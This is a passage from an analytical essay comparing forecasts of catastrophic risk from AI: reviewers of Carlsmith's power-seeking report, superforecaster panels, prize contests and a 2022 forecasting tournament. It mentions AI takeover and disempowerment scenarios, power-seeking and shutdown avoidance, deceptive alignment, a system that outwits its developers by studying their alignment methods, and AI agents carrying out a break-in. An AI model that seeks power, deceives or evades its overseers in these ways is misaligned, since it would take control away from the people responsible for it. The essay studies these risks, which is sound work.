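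The table compares them with Carlsmith and four other reviewers. Daniel Kokotajlo later led the AI 2027 forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner later worked at OpenAI, David Wallace is a philosopher and Ben Garfinkel studies AI governance. The overall figures are the ones the reviewers stated, which don't always equal the product of the probabilities they gave the premises.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Large failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
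|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no figure | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

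Thorstad thought such systems were more likely to be possible by 2070 than Carlsmith did. But his overall estimate is more than 200,000 times lower, mostly because he gave much lower probabilities for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for each of those two, his overall estimate would have been about 0.7%.

Thorstad developed his doubts about instrumental convergence in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He accepts that power would help many agents achieve their goals, but argues that they wouldn't necessarily pursue it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent that does pursue some power may also want far less than it would need to disempower humanity. Thorstad examined theorems that researchers have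 used to argue that AI agents will seek power. He found that many of them establish something weaker, for example that an agent will tend to keep its options open or avoid shutdown. They also assume very little about the choices human designers make.

This is a serious gap in the case for alignment difficulty, but it is not evidence that the premise is false. A reader whom Thorstad persuades should return to the probability they would give the premise without instrumental convergence, and would need a further reason to put it at 0.1% rather than, say, 10%. Carlsmith has since moved some way towards the criticism. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024), he suggested that classic analyses of AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many ways. If they couldn't, a system deciding whether to seek power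 would face a more complicated trade-off.

Garfinkel, too, found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report, in his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He was wary of describing AI systems as having "objectives", and thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. He was also unsure what would count as disempowerment. He asked about the world of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains dominate the economy, and Carlsmith agreed that some versions of it would be an edge case. Two reviewers who both give disempowerment a 30% probability may therefore be forecasting different things.

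Carlsmith's report shifted Garfinkel's views most where it discussed why people might use AI systems they know are misaligned, meaning that the systems' aims conflict with their users'. Garfinkel said he would probably have changed his views more on other points if he had not already encountered them in earlier drafts and conversations.

Aschenbrenner, who answered the same questionnaire in August 2021, gave the same figures as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and large failures. He expected the technology later and was more optimistic about what would happen after a disaster. He thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI abilities grew explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He expected that no single system would dominate, that defenders could improve cybersecurity and control access to computing power, and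 that other AI systems would help them. He thought any systems people failed to correct would probably have values only subtly different from human ones, so he gave catastrophe a 50% chance even then.

Kokotajlo's figures are higher than Carlsmith's on every premise. His median estimate for when such systems would arrive was 2030, and he thought full disempowerment was 95% likely once AI systems had done $1 trillion of damage.

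Soares was just as pessimistic about that step in his *Comments* on the report (2021). He argued that a system able to do $1 trillion of damage might need only slightly more ability to kill everyone, so humanity might never get a "warning shot", a lesser disaster that alerts people to the danger. He also expected people to waste any warning they did get. He called Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments would still not stop the research that makes viruses more dangerous.

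Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling. He replied that the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were also instructive, given the strong public reaction against nuclear power. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone regained control of it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. He also told Soares that he was considering changing his own figure for disempowerment, because a world bad enough for the trillion-dollar failure is more likely to be bad enough for disempowerment too.

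Several of these reviewers' conclusions depend on how people would respond to a warning shot, and the historical examples are mixed. The break-in at Hugging Face was far too small to show how governments would react to a trillion-dollar disaster.

The overall column can be misleading. Wallace gave only 2%, largely because he put the chance of such systems becoming possible by 2070 at 10%. If they do become possible by then, his figures imply a 17% chance of disempowerment, compared with about 8% for Carlsmith, 4% for Aschenbrenner and 2% for Garfinkel. A reader in late 2026, who has seen AI agents plan and carry out a break-in at a real company, may well put timelines near 100% and would then find Wallace's review more alarming than the original report. This adjustment is rough because the date of arrival also affects the other premises. Soares, for example, thought humanity's odds would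 be much better if the technology came after 2070.

The reviewers also read Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. Four of the twelve gave exactly 80% for incentives. Rohin Shah, who wrote about the report in the Alignment Newsletter, gave his own probabilities for the premises without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, and later said he would raise it to about 4%. This is some evidence that a reader could reach Carlsmith's answer without copying it, although Shah had given Carlsmith comments earlier.

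### The multi-stage objection

Soares objected to the method as well as the figures. People who want to look reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they may give each step in an argument about 50%. Multiplying these gives 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those two numbers, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the number of steps. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, thought the premises encourage readers to picture a single dangerous system, when safety requires that nobody releases one. On that view, some premises deserve very high probabilities, which people are reluctant to give.

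A small example shows how the mistake arises. Suppose a disaster requires three separate failures, and that governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Under incompetent governments each failure has a 90% chance of happening, and under competent ones it has a 10% chance. Someone who considers any one failure alone should give it 50%, and multiplying three such answers gives 12.5%. But the true probability of disaster is

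0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365, or about 37%.

The lower answer ignores that each failure is evidence about the governments. After one failure they are probably incompetent, so the chance of a second is 82%, and after two the chance of a third is 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the correct answer of 37%.

Multiplication is therefore safe if each probability assumes that the earlier premises have come true. Carlsmith asked for this, but he also warned that people find it hard to imagine having accepted the earlier premises. The reviews offer some evidence that he was right. Soares got 77% with a three-step version of the argument and about 69% with all six steps. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. These differences are noticeable but small compared with the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. The effect could be larger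 for someone whose probabilities are all close to 50%.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. His example was a prediction that lightning will hit you while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who refused to break that prediction into parts would probably overestimate its probability. He thought the case for AI catastrophe needs at least three steps, because powerful AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem and people have to fail to solve it. A three-step version in his appendix, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also comes to about 5%. But he had tried to keep his figures consistent across the versions, so their agreement is not an independent check.

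Soares then applied the same method to the chance of survival. Suppose humanity survives only if three conditions hold: it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone who gives these conditions 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith found the example helpful, but pointed out that humanity might survive even if not all three held, for instance if the technology came sooner and researchers still coped.

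Carlsmith is right about this example, since multiplying is valid only when every step is necessary. His own last three premises pass that test better, because almost any AI takeover story includes enormous damage and a permanent loss of human control. But Soares's example does show that whoever writes the list of steps can push the answer up or down. A reader can guard against this by also estimating the conclusion's probability directly and comparing the two.

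### The superforecasters' review

The superforecasters who reviewed the report gave both kinds of estimate. Open Philanthropy funded their work through a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over after FTX collapsed.

Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, wrote individual reviews in September 2022. Seventeen agreed to have their reviews published. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team and challenge one another. Other superforecasters added their judgements there too. After a final round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

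| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Large failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall, as stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the six figures | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

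The final panel gave the early part of the argument a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Its figures for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to about 42%, twice his 21%. Its total was still much lower than his because it expected people to prevent or contain the damage. They differ most over disempowerment, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times the panel's.

The gap on catastrophe is different in kind. Someone who gives that premise 40% may think that AI systems would run the world well, or that losing power would not ruin humanity's prospects. Carlsmith regarded this as largely a question of ethics, and a good forecasting record does not qualify someone to answer it. If the panel had given the premise Carlsmith's 95% instead of 40%, the product of its probabilities would be about 0.5%.

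The panel's stated 1% differs from the 0.2% product because the median of several people's totals need not equal the product of their median answers. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 10% and 90%, a second gives them 90% and 10%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives totals of 9%, 9% and 4%, with a median of 9%.

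Some superforecasters also gave totals that didn't match their probabilities for the premises. One AI expert put the overall risk at 15%, although that person's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.4%. This could be the multi-stage effect, a misunderstanding of the questions or both. The multi-stage effect can't explain the panel's results as a whole, because the mismatch was reversed in September 2022, when the product was 0.9% and the stated median was 0.3%.

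The overall median rose from 0.3% to 1% between the two rounds. Discussion may have persuaded some forecasters, but new people had also joined and eight months had passed, so the medians don't show how many individuals changed their minds.

Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task a human can. The panel gave a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, which looks low in late 2026, and a 40% chance by 2070. If AGI existed by 2070, the panel thought there was a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. This figure is higher than the 1% partly because it is conditional on AGI arriving and covers another 130 years.

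Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing the results. Most of the written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust bare numbers from superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower. He compared himself to domain experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament who had kept disagreeing with superforecasters about extinction.

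His reason for updating follows from Bayes' rule. If higher figures from the panel would have made him more worried, lower figures had to make him at least slightly less worried. The change could be small because he had thought lower figures were more likely, but he didn't record that expectation in advance, so nobody can check it.

Carlsmith's other reasons are reasonable but not decisive. A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is weak evidence of accuracy about 2070. But as he acknowledged, much of forecasting skill may lie in how people weigh considerations that everyone already knows. That skill might not show up in a written review, so unpersuasive reviews are only a modest reason to discount the numbers.

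### Who employed the author and paid for the reviews

Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, solicited the twelve reviews and paid for the superforecasters. The reviewers and forecasters all answered questions built around his six premises, so critics mostly assigned probabilities to the steps in Carlsmith's version of the argument instead of writing their own. Some of these critics had also helped shape it, since he thanked Garfinkel and Soares for comments on earlier stages of the project.

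Open Philanthropy already funds AI safety, so it would presumably have welcomed reviews that confirmed a substantial risk. Seven of the twelve reviewers gave lower overall estimates than Carlsmith's original 5%, as did the superforecasters, and Open Philanthropy and Carlsmith published the results anyway. This counts against the suspicion that they published only favourable reviews. It doesn't remove the subtler problem that an organisation with a view on AI risk chose which argument to test and whom to ask.

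Carlsmith raised a similar doubt about himself. He wrote that the people he talked to most about these issues were "heavily selected" for being concerned about them, and that he was too, because he had chosen to work on existential risk. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities but admitted this was difficult.

He has since acquired a more direct conflict of interest. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the written principles that guide it. Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* profile also lists him as working there on Claude's constitution. He accepted shares as part of his pay. A commenter objected that someone whose evaluations might show a model to be unsafe should not stand to lose a lot of money by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real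 but said he would take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family, and might give them up later. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, so its shares now have a public price.

Carlsmith's new job can't have biased the 2021 figures or the increase in May 2022, because he took it more than three years after both. It also doesn't change any of the premises. A reader could delete his row from the table of reviewers and still have an argument to assess, along with other people's probabilities for it.

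His statements since then need more careful reading. In the post announcing the move, he gave a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future. He also wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. These claims are awkward for a new employee to publish, though some critics would call them advertising.

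The terms of his employment matter most for his estimate of alignment difficulty. Carlsmith may write freely about AI in general if he makes clear that he isn't speaking for Anthropic, but he needs the company's approval to publish anything about his work there. He now sees confidential evidence about how well Claude follows its principles, and he has a professional stake in the answer. If he lowered his figure for alignment difficulty from 40% to 10%, the original 5% estimate would fall to about 1.3%. Readers could check his reasons only if he based the change on published experiments.

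## Prizes for arguments that would change a funder's forecast

Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, and they mostly answered questions about his premises. Two later contests let almost anyone submit their own argument, and offered money for changing the funder's views. The FTX Future Fund announced the first in September 2022, with prizes of up to $1.5 million, but FTX collapsed before the fund could award any. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and paid six winners a total of $225,000.

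### The Future Fund's thresholds

In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022), Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that a mistake about AI could misdirect hundreds of millions of dollars. They strongly suspected they had made one. They thought AI might be a "misguided sideshow" or might deserve even more money, or that the Fund might be working on the wrong part of the problem. They stated three probabilities and how far an entry would have to move each one to win.

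| Question | Probability stated | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will loss of control over it cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential? | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% | not offered |

The probabilities were Beckstead's own. The Fund defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that changed the world as much as such AI would. The Fund also offered $200,000 prizes for a new standard work on one of these questions or a standard critique of the Fund's position, and at least six smaller prizes.

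Bayes' rule shows roughly how strong an argument had to be. Moving Beckstead from 15% to 7% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 against catastrophe, and moving him to 35% takes about 3 in favour. For the $1.5 million prize, an optimist needed a ratio of about 6 and a pessimist about 17, so the top prize was harder to win by arguing that the danger was greater.

These ratios are not extreme, but Beckstead already knew the best-known arguments, so an entry had to contain something new to him. He thought Carlsmith's estimates were reasonable, though perhaps somewhat low overall, and said the reviews of Carlsmith's report would not have won large prizes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had started an entry arguing that the risk was high. He told Beckstead that he felt stuck because he didn't know which points Beckstead's view depended on.

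The Fund would judge the entries itself, and would not hear appeals or explain its decisions to the losers. It did not plan to read every entry, and would rely partly on people it trusted to point out good work. Beckstead and colleagues conceded that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that the spending was a mistake. As a check, Good Judgment would choose a panel of superforecasters to read some of the most popular entries. If the panel thought the Fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, that entrant could still receive $200,000 or more.

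This check might have mattered, because superforecasters later gave a forecast of 6%, already below the threshold for the $500,000 prize, on almost the same question as the first one in the table.

Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, asked the Fund to add a judge who was less worried about AI. The blogger nostalgebraist thought experts had little reason to enter, because Open Philanthropy had already paid for critical reviews of its other AI reports without much effect. One reviewer, the economist Dietrich Vollrath, put the chance of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote that he believed his own view more strongly after the reviews. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, replied that he had answered every review and that they were more favourable than nostalgebraist implied.

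FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about six weeks before the contest's deadline. The Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that the Fund would very probably never pay the prizes. He advised entrants to save their work for Open Philanthropy's contest.

### The 2023 contest

Open Philanthropy had announced a replacement contest that same month. A commenter on *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022) brought up the Future Fund's bold thresholds, but the new contest had none. It kept the questions about the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Its rules (Open Philanthropy, 2023) gave only the range of the judges' probabilities, about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second.

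The judges were employees of Open Philanthropy, which kept their names secret so that entrants would not tailor their essays to one person's beliefs. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the marks and clarifying the underlying concepts for 33%. An essay could therefore do well without changing anyone's probability estimate, for example by identifying a crux.

There were 135 submissions. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Jason Schukraft (2023) listed six winners.

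| Prize | Winner | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | *AGI and the EMH* |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* |
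| $25,000 | Alex Bates | *'Dissolving' AI Risk* |

Only the first essay is mainly about when AGI will arrive. Bates's essay combined survey answers about each stage of an argument for catastrophe. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, objected that the essay treated the stages as independent, which is the mistake behind the multiple-stage fallacy.

### What interest rates say about AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tried to work out from bond prices when investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The "EMH" of their title is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information. Their argument runs as follows:

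1. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead.
2. When people save less, borrowers must pay more to attract money, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) go up.
3. Transformative AI would either make people much richer or kill them, so if investors expected it soon, long-term real rates would be high.
4. Those rates were low. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and had been below zero that March.

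Either transformative AI is probably decades away, then, or investors are badly wrong. Economists summarise the first two steps in the equation

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including their chance of dying), g is economic growth and σ is how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

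To allow for uncertainty, the essay then assumes that transformative AI has a 15% chance (the Future Fund's figure) of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. The effect on the 30-year real rate depends on how soon investors expect the technology.

| Investors' assumed chance of transformative AI | Percentage points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
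| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

A funder can learn almost nothing from the argument about whether AI is dangerous. In the 45% case, raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

If the argument is sound, a funder who trusts markets should give much less weight to very early dates, while one who thinks the markets are wrong should bet against government bonds, or borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety now. Chow and colleagues estimated that a correction would be worth about $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone.

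They had some evidence for the mechanism. In four countries, higher real interest rates had tended to come before faster growth. For extinction, they had to rely on studies of individuals, such as one finding that people in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy.

The argument is much stronger against very short timelines than against Beckstead's 20%. With no chance of transformative AI, the model predicts a real interest rate of 2.8%, 1.2 points above the actual rate at the end of 2022. That error is slightly larger than the effect of a 20% chance by 2043. The essay treats the error as a known fault of simple models and relies on the differences between scenarios, but an observer who sees only the actual rate can't tell how much of it comes from AI.

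One reply is that nobody makes money by correcting market prices that misjudge the risk of extinction. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' appendix about stock prices pointed out that no financial analyst will earn a fee for finding out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Someone who bets on rising interest rates profits only if other investors come to agree before the catastrophe. Chow and colleagues accept this for a sudden takeover that markets never see coming, but note that a person who expects one could still gain by borrowing and spending now. Few people, however, could borrow enough to affect a national interest rate.

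A better reply for the case where AI goes well is that growth might not raise rates. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which people differ in what they own, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprinted his summary. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. This could happen if, for example, the gains go to people who own shares, while those who buy safe bonds expect to have less to spend and so save more. Chow and colleagues had anticipated the objection about inequality. They thought the wealthy minority would largely determine interest rates, and that growth of 30% was impossible unless most people benefited.

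Bond market data give the reply some support. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates on which leading laboratories released models. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. Under the equation above, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extinction or utopia. It seems at least as likely that the equation leaves something out. Low rates in 2022 are therefore weak evidence that investors were ignoring transformative AI.

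The 30-year real rate has risen by about 1.4 points since the essay appeared, to around 3% in August 2026. Robertson reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) that investors blamed heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. The increase is a little more than the model would predict if investors had gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance by 2043. But companies can borrow to build data centres without anyone expecting 30% growth. In March 2026, when the rate was 2.75%, Halperin still thought markets were not confidently predicting anything so drastic (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

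### Evolution and the sharp left turn

Pope's essay is about the "sharp left turn", a hypothesis from Soares, the most pessimistic of Carlsmith's reviewers. According to this hypothesis, an AI system's abilities may at some point extend to many new areas while the training that made it safe stops working. Advocates often point to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have as many surviving descendants as possible, but people invented contraception once they became clever enough.

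Pope argued that human abilities shot ahead once people could pass on a significant amount of knowledge, which then built up over generations. For most of the past, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. AI developers don't throw away what a system has learned in this way, so Pope did not expect a similar leap. In the comments on Schukraft's post, he said that the essay also considers two other ways AI abilities could jump suddenly, and argues that developers could keep such systems aligned.

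If the part about evolution is sound, the human example no longer supports the sharp left turn, but some people have other reasons to believe in it.

The commenter Max H gave one. He thought Pope had a decent argument that current training methods were unlikely to produce a sharp left turn. But he thought human-level systems are different however developers train them, because they can deceive people and think about their own situation. A small, gradual improvement might then be enough for a system to outwit its developers. Pope replied that his two scenarios already involved AI at or above the human level. Max H answered that Pope had not considered an AI that studied the methods used to align it, including any bugs in them.

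Max H's objection leaves Pope's point about evolution mostly intact. It moves the dispute to whether alignment methods would keep working on a system that understands them. Researchers can investigate that question by experimenting on AI systems.

### Whether the judges changed their minds

A commenter asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft replied that its staff held a range of opinions. He wrote of those who had served as judges: "I wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ..." He added that he was not surprised the winners were more sceptical of AI risk, because the contest had looked for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's views.

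Another commenter asked whether any entry had changed any judge's mind, and how. Nobody from Open Philanthropy answered in that discussion, and the organisation doesn't appear to have published any judge's probabilities from before and after reading the essays. Schukraft's sentence would be true if one judge's view had changed a lot or if several judges' views had changed slightly. His explanation for the winners' scepticism is also incomplete, since an essay arguing for a 90% risk would have challenged a panel whose highest estimate was about 50%.

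The Future Fund's design would have produced a clearer answer. If Beckstead had paid someone $500,000 for moving him from 15% to 7%, everyone would have known that he had changed his mind and which argument had persuaded him. But because the threshold was fixed, a change from 15% to 8% could have missed the prize, and nobody else could have checked whether his real probability was 8% or 7%. A change in the Fund's grants would have been better evidence that his view had changed.

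The Fund said it was judging the contest itself to improve its own decisions, and that it did not expect others to treat its verdicts as authoritative. That is a good reason for a funder, but outsiders who use the verdicts to decide which arguments are right are still taking the Fund's word for it.

Open Philanthropy could have fixed part of this with little effort by asking each judge to write down a probability before and after reading each finalist, and publishing the figures without names. It could also have allowed replies. In November 2022 Cohen, who later won a third prize, suggested that reviewers share their comments with entrants and let them respond before the final decision. Mowshowitz had written a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay but did not think to enter it, and he regretted this when the essay won.

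Open Philanthropy gave its largest single award, $75,000, outside the contest. It went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and domain experts estimated the risk of extinction and tried to persuade one another. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended grants of $6.3 million for the institute's future research.

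## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, organised it with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. Tetlock's earlier research had identified the superforecasters.

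Analysts chose the experts from about 500 volunteers by reviewing their publications and work history. The final group had 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, along with 15 people who studied long-run risks in general. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement puts a lot of money and effort into preventing existential catastrophe. In the 2024 podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (80,000 Hours), Karger called the experts a convenience sample and did not claim that they represented their fields.

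### Four rounds of forecasts

The tournament covered 59 questions, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses its results. Everyone forecast the chance of extinction and of lesser catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, on matters such as the cost of training AI systems. They did this in four stages:

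1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's figures.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the members debated and revised again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise once more.

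The first stage recorded what participants believed before anyone tried to persuade them, which Open Philanthropy's essay contest did not do for its judges. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the organisers paid the winners cash prizes. Those votes measured persuasion only loosely, since people can find a comment useful without changing their minds.

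The organisers spent about six months on definitions. Extinction by AI meant AI killing everyone or reducing the world's population below 5,000. A catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. These definitions are narrower than Carlsmith's, because they exclude futures in which people survive but permanently lose power to AI systems.

### Paying for a forecast about 2100

For the shorter-range questions, the organisers set money aside to pay for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance and says so can expect a penalty of

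0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16.

If the same person says 50%, the expected penalty rises to 0.25, and if they say 0% it rises to 0.20.

Paying forecasters in 2100 for accurate predictions would motivate hardly anyone, and those who correctly predicted human extinction could never collect the money. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed paying people for predicting other forecasters' answers instead. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two independent teams, and each person earns more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to try to work out the truth too.

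The scheme's weakness is that it depends on recruiting at least some people who will do careful work regardless of the prize, and on the others knowing it. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy guess would be zero, a quick web search would give 100 million, and careful modelling would give 500 million. They could all win by saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

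Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that resolved soon afterwards, in a study that Open Philanthropy helped fund. They split 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group had no reward for accuracy, another earned money under a proper scoring rule, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but much weaker evidence that it works for questions about 2100, where superforecasters have no record. If superforecasters share a mistake, people scored this way earn money by repeating it.

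Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using private knowledge. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large teams don't help with unpublished results inside an AI company, which outsiders have no way to find.

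The tournament asked participants for three answers to each long-range question: their own forecast, a prediction of what superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what experts would say. Participants could earn money only from the two predictions. The well-known results are participants' own forecasts, so nobody directly gained or lost money by giving a high or low chance of extinction.

### What each group predicted about AI

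Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians. The expert figures come from the 29 or 30 AI specialists who answered.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

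An argument would need a likelihood ratio of about 8 to move a superforecaster from 0.38% to 3%. The Future Fund would have paid $500,000 for an argument with a ratio of 2 or 3.

One explanation is that people who build careers on a danger exaggerate it. The forecasts for natural disasters such as asteroid strikes are some evidence against this, because both groups put the chance that one would cause extinction by 2100 at about 0.004%. Experts who inflated every danger should have inflated that one too. But the geological record gives a rough rate for asteroid strikes, and a biased forecaster has much more freedom to exaggerate where no such record exists.

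In the teams' written summaries, people with low forecasts argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down the millions who live in remote places. They also expected governments to keep AI away from critical systems. People with high forecasts replied that an AI system might use bioweapons, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, might act first to avoid being shut down, and might need to succeed only once. The point about remote places can't explain much of the disagreement. It matters for extinction but hardly at all for the death of 10% of humanity, and the experts' forecast for the latter was still more than five times the superforecasters'.

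Timelines explain some of the disagreement between the two groups. The median expert expected advanced AI by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060. They disagreed much more about its economic effects. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

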